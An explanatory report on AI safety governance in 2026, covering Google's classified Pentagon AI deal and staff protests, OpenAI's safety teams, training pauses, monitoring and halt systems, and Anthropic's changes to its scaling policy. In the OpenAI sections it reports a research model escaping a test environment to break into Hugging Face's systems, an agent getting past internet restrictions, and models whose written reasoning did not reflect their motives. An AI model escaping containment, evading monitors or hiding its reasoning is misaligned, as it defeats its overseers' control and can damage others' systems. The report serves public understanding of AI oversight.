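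That December the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal that gives its workforce access to commercial AI. Google Cloud (2025) announced that its Gemini model would be the first on the portal, available to 3 million civilian and military personnel for unclassified work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said at the launch that the department had "very little to show" for the previous five years of AI (DefenseScoop, 2025). In March 2026 Google added a tool that let staff build their own agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence (Kelly, 2026). Its ready-made agents did office work such as summarising meeting notes and drawing up budgets.

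Versions of ChatGPT and of Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's xAI, soon joined Gemini on the portal, according to Lopez in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. Michael told Bloomberg in March that the Pentagon was starting with unclassified work because most of its users were there, "and then we'll get to classified and top secret". Talks with Google about classified networks had already begun.

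### The classified agreement

On 27 April 2026, more than 580 employees sent a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work. The count soon passed 600. More than twenty of the signatories were directors or vice presidents, and about a third of all signatories withheld their names for fear of retaliation.

Their main argument was that Google would have to take the Pentagon's word that users were respecting any limits in a contract. The military keeps its classified networks separate from the public internet, so Google would not be able to see what users asked Gemini or what they did with the answers.

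Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. that day, according to an anonymous source in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Turner, who had spent months trying to prevent it, learned of the signing at 11:45 that night from a Signal group chat. He says Google never announced the deal to staff.

A Pentagon official confirmed that the agreement existed, and Google said it had amended a contract to give the Pentagon API access, which lets a customer's own software call the model directly. On 1 May the War Department (the Trump administration's new name for the Defense Department) listed Google among eight companies whose AI it would deploy on classified networks for "lawful operational use".

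The detailed terms are less certain. They come from a report in The Information that relied on a single anonymous source, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. Reuters could not verify them, in a story that The Jerusalem Post carried. The phrase "all lawful use" has stronger support than the other terms, because a second anonymous source confirmed it for Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) and the official wording of 1 May is close to it.

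According to The Information, Google's contract lets the Pentagon use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose" and gives Google no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions. Google must also help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. The contract states that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" either domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control.

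Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, thinks that this sentence has no legal force. It discourages such uses, but the Pentagon would not break the contract by going ahead with them. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, also sees a gap in the phrase about oversight, because "appropriate" oversight need not require a person to make a decision after a target is chosen and before the order to fire.

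The word "lawful" also restricts less than it seems to because, as Platformer points out, essentially no federal law governs military AI and no statute addresses autonomous weapons. On surveillance, legal experts currently consider it lawful for officials to buy personal data from commercial brokers and have an AI model assemble it into profiles of Americans. Until Congress acts, the clause permits much of what the letter's signatories feared.

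Bullock and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, both judged Google's terms weaker than those OpenAI had agreed to in February. OpenAI says it kept full discretion over its safety mechanisms. Bullock and Ó hÉigeartaigh were comparing extracts, so a clause that nobody has leaked could change their assessment.

### Why the second protest failed

The 2026 letter drew far fewer signatures than the 2018 petition. A week after the signing it had about 1,000, according to an anonymous DeepMind researcher in Beatrice Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026). In the same article, Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, says protest has become harder because layoffs have made technology workers easier to replace and more cautious. She says Google also learned from Maven and shut down many internal mailing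 lists and its internal social network. The DeepMind researcher said some colleagues had not heard of the letter and many did not know about the deal.

Those explanations are plausible, but big petitions were still possible at Google. ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026) reported that union leaders delivered one in July 2026 with 4,500 signatures, asking for protection against layoffs. Perhaps fewer employees cared about the Pentagon than about their own jobs. The comparison is a bit unfair, though, because the people who wrote the April letter were trying to act before the end of a negotiation that management had not announced. Still, the subject was not new to staff, since at least 800 Google employees had publicly backed Anthropic's limits on military use in February.

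A larger letter might have failed anyway, because Google had more to lose by refusing the Pentagon than it did in 2018, when it could satisfy the protesters by letting a small contract run out. By April 2026 the Pentagon had budgeted $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy in that fiscal year alone, and refusing would probably have meant giving up a share of a growing market. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted "any lawful use" terms, so the Pentagon could have done without Google. Google also risked being treated like Anthropic, which the Pentagon had declared a supply chain risk after it refused, a finding that shuts a supplier out of national security systems.

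The earlier protest over Maven still had some effect on the Pentagon. In March 2026 The New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven and they worried it might back out again. Their reluctance may have slowed the talks, but it did not lead to stricter terms.

Turner thinks that the protesters needed a few people whom Google could not do without. He wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight procedures and sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Junior staff reviewed it, but the senior staff never answered Turner.

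Turner also lobbied Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project. Dean had signed the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons, and in 2026 he signed a court brief in support of Anthropic. Turner believes that Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to resign. He guesses that Dean made no such threat, since the contract would otherwise contain some binding limits. This reasoning is circular because it assumes that a threat would have worked, when Pichai might have let Dean resign.

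### The drone swarm contest

Google pulled out of one military project in 2026, a $100 million Pentagon prize contest for technology that would let commanders direct swarms of autonomous drones by voice. It had advanced in the contest before telling the government on 11 February that it was withdrawing. The official reason was a lack of "resourcing", but records that Bloomberg reviewed showed that the decision followed an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*.

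Google's withdrawal after the review is evidence that its safety and ethics staff still had some influence. The review came a year after the company deleted its weapons pledge and more than two months before the April letter, so the letter cannot explain it. Google did not publicise the withdrawal, and there may have been other refusals that outsiders never heard about. However, the records show only that the decision came after the review, not that the review caused it. A shortage of engineers could also have contributed. The $100 million was the value of the whole contest, so Google gave up only a chance at some of that money.

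The voice-control system for drone swarms was also easier for the ethics reviewers to judge than the classified agreement would have been, because its use was obvious before anyone built it. Gemini is a general-purpose model, and an officer might use it both to summarise a report and to help plan a strike. The reviewers can keep Google from building a particular weapon, but if Google cannot see how a customer uses Gemini, they have no way to stop the customer from making it part of one.

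### The case for working with the Pentagon

After the April letter, management told staff in a memo that Google "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to. In 2025, management had already argued that the US was competing for AI leadership, and that if the leading American companies stayed out of military work, states without such scruples might gain the advantage. A spokesperson said Google remained committed to the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The reported contract includes that commitment, but in language that does not bind the Pentagon.

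The Pentagon argues that companies should not dictate how it fights. An aircraft manufacturer does not approve missions, and Google's leaders are not elected. The argument has some merit, since a chief executive is a poor substitute for a legislature. But it is strongest where a legislature has already set limits, and Congress has set hardly any for military AI.

Google management's most practical argument comes from Maven. When Google left, the Pentagon found another supplier and the programme grew. If the military will buy the technology anyway, it may be better for it to buy from a company with an ethics review. But the supplier then needs some say over how the customer uses its product, and Google reportedly agreed to give that up.

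Hassabis has made a similar case for staying inside a large company. He told his biographer that he had once wanted safety guarantees that did not depend on trust, but later decided to build trust and keep a seat "at the table." Turner replies that Hassabis did not secure a single binding limit in the Pentagon contract by doing so. He admits that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, which outsiders cannot check.

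Much of the known use is also mundane. The anonymous DeepMind researcher conceded that models like Gemini are too large and slow to run on a drone. The researcher worried more about precedent, because companies that hand over today's models with few conditions will find it hard to ask for stricter ones when the models become more capable.

### Resignations and the union campaign

Turner left on 9 June 2026. Days later a Google director resigned over the Pentagon contracts (Collins, 2026, *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*). On 5 August Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman, and Dean and several other senior researchers announced they were leaving. Current and former employees told Fortune (2026) that a "bruising internal fight over defense contracts", delayed models and earlier departures had all contributed to the discontent at DeepMind. Dean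 has given no public sign that he left because of the agreement.

More people quit in October. Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who had signed the April letter, resigned over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli governments. Several other DeepMind workers told the BBC that they had resigned or were about to, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). There is no report that any of these departures changed the agreement.

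Liguori spoke publicly despite a lifetime agreement not to disparage Google, and this coincided with a smaller concession from the company. In early November, Breese reports, a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the non-disparagement clause against former workers. People who leave can now warn others with less fear of a lawsuit, which gives safety work a little more attention, though not necessarily more influence.

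DeepMind's British staff have also tried to gain a formal say through a union. In May Google refused to recognise two unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that can trigger a ballot (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026, citing WIRED). A Google DeepMind spokesperson said the company had listened to employees on both sides and acted in good faith. Meanwhile, a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces, and Google agreed to let a third union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices (Stan, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, 2026).

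*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that by 1 December the organisers were preparing for a vote among about 1,200 London employees. They want staff to have the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, especially work on technology that would let armed forces automate killing. Union recognition might not be enough to secure that right. When Google rejected the unions' request in May, it described the request as one to bargain over pay, hours and holiday, which would not cover a right to refuse projects. Even if staff won that right, Google could still sell Gemini to the Pentagon and give the work to employees who did not object.

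## OpenAI's safety teams, 2023 to 2026

Safety researchers at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, fought over how the company built its models, and the first big dispute was about computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its co-founder and chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and a longtime researcher, Jan Leike. The team was to find ways of controlling superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system smarter than all humans combined. OpenAI admitted that it did not know how to steer such a system or keep it from going rogue. It promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

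### What 20 per cent meant

Compute is processing capacity on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Safety researchers need a lot of it because they have to test methods for controlling large models on models of that size.

A casual reader would take the promise to mean a fifth of everything OpenAI had. It was smaller than that, because the 20 per cent applied only to what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company kept adding chips. Suppose, to pick a number, that its stock grew fivefold over the four years. A team with the full 20 per cent of the 2023 stock would then have had

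20% ÷ 5 = 4%

of the total.

The timetable was unclear too. Kahn's Fortune investigation, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), quotes a source who said nobody told the team whether it would get 20 per cent in each of the four years or 5 per cent a year. OpenAI could have given the team 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the commitment in the fourth. If so, nobody could have shown that OpenAI had broken its promise until the fourth year, which began in July 2026.

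### What the team received

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received close to 20 per cent of the July 2023 compute stock. It got far less, from the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. This is weaker evidence of a broken promise than it sounds, because the team lasted only about ten months. At 5 per cent a year, OpenAI would have owed it about 4 per cent by the end, and Kahn's sources gave no figure for what it did receive.

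OpenAI's researchers could request "flex" compute, extra capacity for projects that came up between quarterly budgets. According to the same sources, executives routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Fortune. The team still published experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

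In November 2023 Sutskever, the team's most powerful member, who also sat on OpenAI's board, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned after the staff rebelled. Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said compute became harder to get after that, because nobody else on the team had the standing to argue for it. Another source said the shortage dated from the team's first days. Both accounts may be right, and in both the public promise did little to help the team get chips.

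Sutskever formally left in May 2024, and Leike resigned two days later. OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 and reassigned those who remained. In a series of posts on 17 May, Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said the team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute. He also described a long disagreement with OpenAI's leaders over the company's core priorities (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*).

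Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and agreed that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They said OpenAI would put much more emphasis on testing the models it was developing than on theories about controlling later ones. This approach is defensible because researchers can check their ideas against a model that exists. That advantage explains the change of direction, but not why OpenAI denied chips to Leike's team.

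Most of the evidence about the team comes from anonymous sources, some of whom may have had grievances. They also had a financial reason to keep quiet, because OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements that let it take back their vested equity if they criticised the company. Altman said he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its exit paperwork.

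### The Mission Alignment team

OpenAI created another team, Mission Alignment, in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam. In February 2026 Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded it too. Achiam became the company's "chief futurist", and the half-dozen or so other members moved to different teams. OpenAI said such reorganisations are routine in a fast-moving company.

OpenAI's Mission Alignment team mainly helped employees and the public understand the company's mission, which is to make sure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. Despite its name, it did not take over Superalignment's work. It had no veto over releases, so safety work probably lost some attention inside the company, but very little influence, when OpenAI closed the team.

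### The rival-release clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, first published in 2023 and revised in April 2025, sets two capability thresholds for dangerous models. OpenAI will not release a model with a "High" capability, such as serious help with a biological weapon, until it has sufficiently minimised the risk. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

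In the 2025 revision, OpenAI added a clause that lets it lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

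OpenAI reasons that its own restrictions prevent less harm once a dangerous capability is on the market. That is true of some dangers. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, refusing to give that help in ChatGPT protects fewer people. The clause is also more honest than a promise the company would quietly drop under pressure.

But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions, and staying safer than a careless rival is a low standard. The clause also makes a unilateral commitment depend on the least cautious competitor. Several companies with similar clauses could each lower their safeguards in response to the others, though the duty to announce any change would at least let outsiders see it happening.

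### The August pause

In 2026 OpenAI slowed down even though its rivals had not changed their behaviour. In July one of its research models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

OpenAI explained its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff tested the safeguards on smaller runs. A significant number of other jobs involving Astra or cyber research were also on hold until they met stricter security rules. OpenAI said the new standards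 had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Safety and alignment jobs were the first to move to the new, more secure systems. Leike's team had struggled to get chips in 2024, so this was a change in priorities, at least for a few weeks.

OpenAI also extended its automated monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which its stronger models used tools. Detectors inside the model pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research, some of it from Anthropic, in which models' written reasoning did not always reflect their motives. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had designed its training to limit that risk.

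In 2026, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the compute it used to run the monitored models. The match with its 2023 promise is a coincidence. OpenAI had promised 20 per cent of all the compute it had in 2023 for research into controlling future systems, while the 2026 estimate is the extra compute used to monitor some of its existing models.

OpenAI explained the pause in general terms, saying that its standards for monitoring, alignment and security had to stay ahead of the growing risks of building and testing models internally. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company told reporters that the measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach and that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the highest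 danger rating under its rules. That rating did not rule out selling the model, and OpenAI set out stronger safeguards for its release.

### The September pause

On 20 September an agent in a training exercise got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models until it could fix the gap and test the repair. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the reason OpenAI gave in its report: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to run, and one of the assumptions in OpenAI's had failed.

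The pause lasted eleven days, until 1 October. That is short compared with the decades in the nuclear cases, but long for a company whose rivals release new models within months. The pause is also the clearest case of an OpenAI safety procedure overriding the company's commercial interest, because the most serious thing the agent had done was consult a chatbot.

Under OpenAI's August rules, staff who received an urgent alert had to pause the activity unless they established within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. In September, the monitoring system detected the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued until two and a half hours had passed. If the August rule covered this alert, which seems likely, the staff missed their deadline by a wide margin. The timings come from *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026),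 日本時事新聞's account of OpenAI's report.

### Safety cases, a halt system and staged reviews

During the pause, on 28 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases like those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability makes a model harder to predict.

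In November OpenAI described *Control Room*, a halt system that connects every research job that runs a model. Once somebody decides to intervene, it stops the model's output within 35 seconds, even if researchers haven't built a stop function into their own programs. It also cuts off output if Control Room itself fails. The system would have helped in September if staff had decided to stop the run but couldn't do so quickly, but it would have made little difference if they spent the two and a half hours deciding.

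OpenAI put these measures together on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's development into three stages. Researchers first train and test the model in a sealed environment without internet access. Employees then use it for ordinary work, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Finally, customers get access to it. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

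OpenAI gave three practical reasons for tightly controlling the research stage, according to 日本時事新聞. Models in training have not yet had all the safety training and reviews that a release requires. Researchers sometimes run them on a larger scale than any customer would, in one case with 10,000 agents working on a single mathematical problem. Training also involves vast numbers of actions that no person checks one by one.

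OpenAI now treats moving a model from the sealed environment to employee use as a major increase in risk, which partly addresses CNAS's worry about internal use. This step used to be easy to overlook because most people think of a release as the moment a model reaches the public.

### The October dismissals

On 1 October, the day the pause ended, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). On 9 October the company added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust.

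The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Korbak said the company blamed the way he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach, but gave him no further details. He said "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models easy to monitor. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes all three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests.

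Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher might break a rule about confidential information while doing useful safety work, and a company might enforce that rule more strictly against people who had become inconvenient. To judge, outsiders would need to know what the three shared, what the policy said, and how OpenAI had treated other employees who broke it. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling what information leaves the company, particularly after a summer of security failures. But outside investigators depend on employees who will talk to them, and the three feared that the dismissals had already made colleagues more reluctant to disagree openly about safety.

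Their letter also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company. On 16 November OpenAI announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

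### David Robinson's resignation

Two days after the news of the dismissals, David Robinson announced in The Atlantic that he had resigned. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches. He said in an interview that "the culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). No report has linked his resignation to the dismissals.

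Robinson mainly criticised OpenAI's habit of releasing a model, then looking for problems and improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. He thought that OpenAI was rushing between launches with too little care, and he wanted it to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) summarises his view as being that the problem was cultural and that adding a rule would not fix it.

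OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. The November reforms support that reply, but they also fit Robinson's criticism, because most of them fixed weaknesses that an incident had just exposed. He resigned before OpenAI announced the reforms, so his departure is not evidence of whether they work. Even if a company has an excellent mechanism for halting work, its staff may hesitate to use it before a launch.

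### Whether power moved or disappeared

Leike's Superalignment team had a research problem and a promise of compute, but nothing in accounts of its work suggests that it could stop a training run or delay a product. By that measure, safety work had more influence in 2026, when OpenAI twice halted training on its most valuable models. A company-wide procedure can also outlast the people who run it, whereas Superalignment lost much of its bargaining power when Sutskever fell out with Altman.

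OpenAI lost a team whose only job was to control systems that did not yet exist. The company says it is still investing heavily in alignment research, and in August it said it was giving more compute to understanding how its models reason and act, but it gave no total for either. In November it conceded that it could not yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during training, so it depends on sealed environments and monitoring. Superalignment's four years would have run until July 2027, and the problem it was set up to solve is still open.

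OpenAI's leaders have kept the final say. They can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations and rewrite the framework that created the group, subject to the board committee's oversight. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union, so changing some of its procedures may now be harder and could have legal consequences.

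The two pauses are also an easy test of whether safety procedures can resist commercial demand. Both came after models had escaped OpenAI's controls, when another escape could have damaged its own systems and its reputation with customers. A harder test would be whether the Safety Advisory Group could stop a launch before anything had gone wrong, with a rival's model due the following week. OpenAI could publish the group's recommendations, with sensitive details removed, and list the ones its leaders rejected. Occasional rejections would be normal. If the group never recommended anything that cost the company much, that would suggest its members had learned to avoid recommendations that leaders would reject.

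If the embedded outside assessors publish a finding that embarrasses OpenAI and keep their access, that would also be evidence that the procedures have some independent force. It would help too if OpenAI reported each year how much of a stated compute total went to alignment research. It did not do so in 2023.

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a post in which Altman and Brockman wrote that pausing alone had put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage. They called for rules requiring every leading developer to prove its safeguards before passing agreed limits. In 2025 OpenAI had responded to the same competitive pressure by reserving the right to lower its safeguards. The new proposal would instead hold rivals to a common standard, but it does not yet specify the first limit or how a company would pass the check.

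## Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI paused in 2026 because its controls had already failed. In September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had promised to pause before that point, whenever its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, arguing that a careful company that pauses alone may leave the world less safe.

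### How the 2023 policy worked

The policy covered only catastrophes, which Anthropic (2023) defined as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage directly caused by an AI model. Anthropic sorted models into safety levels, an idea it took from the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A chess program was at level 1. Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, was at level 2 because it showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but did not seem to add much to what a search engine could provide. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or succeeded half the time on tasks testing for an early ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic left level 4 undefined but promised to define it before training a level 3 model.

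Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to protect the model's weights (its internal parameters) well enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal them. Before letting anyone use the model, Anthropic had to have world-class experts try to make it help cause a catastrophe, and the experts had to fail.

Anthropic would test for the next level each time a model's effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. Anthropic aimed to set the tests to give a warning while the model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute short of real danger, so that a fourfold increase between tests would not be enough to reach it.

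If a test gave a warning and the next level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic could switch them on and continue. Otherwise it had to pause training and investigate. After a false alarm, it had to write better tests and update the policy before resuming. If the model really was close to the next level, training had to stay paused until the safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic had to lock down the weights at once while senior staff considered deleting them.

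Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which customers would keep the models they already had.

The promise was partly aimed at competitors. A company that cannot build its next model until it has solved a safety problem has a commercial reason to solve it. Anthropic hoped that if other leading developers adopted the same rule, they would compete to solve safety problems, in what it called a "race to the top". For this to work, no developer could use a careless competitor as an excuse. Anthropic wrote in a footnote to its 2023 policy that other companies' dangerous models did not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being close to causing a global catastrophe, and Anthropic would invoke it only after consulting governments.

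### The 2024 escape clause

Anthropic widened that exception in October 2024. It could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of the policy's danger thresholds, or soon would, without equivalent safeguards. It would then press the US government to act. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, that the new clause was in a footnote. They call it an "escape clause" and conclude that from then on every safeguard in the policy was conditional in principle. OpenAI added its own clause about rivals' releases six months later.

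Few readers seem to have noticed this. The opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called it "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund report that many people thought the pledge was binding and that Anthropic did not correct them.

The policy did change Anthropic's behavior. The company put the level 3 protections in place, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has stressed how much effort they took. Anthropic also checked its own compliance, and reported in 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It then doubled the interval between tests to six months, because testing every three months had rushed its teams.

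By early 2026 Anthropic's models were approaching another threshold, for AI that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. On 10 February Anthropic (2026) decided that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed it, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing it would have obliged the company to show how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy with one that dropped this threshold and kept only a much higher one. The timing looks bad, although crossing the old threshold would not by itself have forced a pause, and Anthropic had just published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 that covered part of what the old policy would have required.

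### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, the same week the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum over military use. It dropped the pledge to withhold a model until the safeguards were adequate. Anthropic promised to keep its level 3 protections whatever competitors did. It moved most of its more demanding plans into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone. One of these was security strong enough to stop a well-resourced state from stealing a model's weights.

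Williams and Freund point out that this reversed the starting position. Under the 2024 clause, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors were careless. After the change, it began with weaker safeguards and would tighten them if competitors were careful or far behind.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the pledge with two kinds of public document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The goals are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic grades itself on them in public and says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot meet it. By April it had met two goals by launching some ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how keeping user data differently could improve its safeguards.

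Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, covering the models customers can use and any internal model that poses significantly more risk. It must give its reasons for going ahead, and must admit when a model is dangerous in absolute terms even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a second oversight body, must also approve if the decision depends heavily on the argument that competitors have already created most of the risk.

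Anthropic must get outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers what the company calls a "highly capable" model and the public version omits so much that a safety researcher could not judge the conclusions. Anthropic's leaders decide whether both conditions hold. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company. They receive a nearly complete text and publish their criticism without the confidential details.

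### When Anthropic must still delay

An appendix to version 3.0 describes two situations in which Anthropic must hold back a model. Both involve highly capable models, which in February meant models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The duty lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

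Anthropic must also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It must then match or exceed those competitors' safety before continuing. It also commits to copying a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost, but this does not necessarily require a delay.

Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are all a few months from a highly capable model, and Anthropic cannot show that it has contained the risk. It must wait if both competitors can show that they have, but it may go ahead if either cannot. The appendix therefore requires nothing in a close race with one careless company, which is the situation that people worried about AI racing usually have in mind. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Because it has to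 stop only if it has clear or strong evidence, it can generally continue when it is unsure.

Anthropic revised the policy four times by July. In April it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, and described this as a clarification. Later that month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review and to approve the reviewers. A revision in May mainly redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. None of these changes added a case in which Anthropic has to delay.

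In July, in version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) redefined "highly capable". A model now qualifies if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress has doubled in speed, automation is plausibly a large part of the reason, and the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling means fitting two years of progress into one. If computing power and training methods each normally improve threefold in a year, effective compute grows

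3 × 3 = 9 times,

and a doubled pace would mean

9 × 9 = 81 times.

The same revision narrowed access to unredacted Risk Reports from all employees with regular clearance to a group of at least 200, with a lightly redacted version for the rest. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of the material. But one of the policy's main checks on redaction had been that employees could see what the public version left out.

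### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic reasoned that the danger to the public depends on all the developers together. If one careful company paused to add safeguards while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic admitted that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

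This argument has some merit. Google's withdrawal from Project Maven did not stop the Pentagon from automating its targeting, and a long pause at one AI company might do as little to slow the others. But it depends on competitors moving just as fast without Anthropic, and they may be racing partly because Anthropic is. A pause by a leading company could also change what governments do. Williams and Freund think it would have been a credible signal of danger that might have prompted the collective action Anthropic says it wants.

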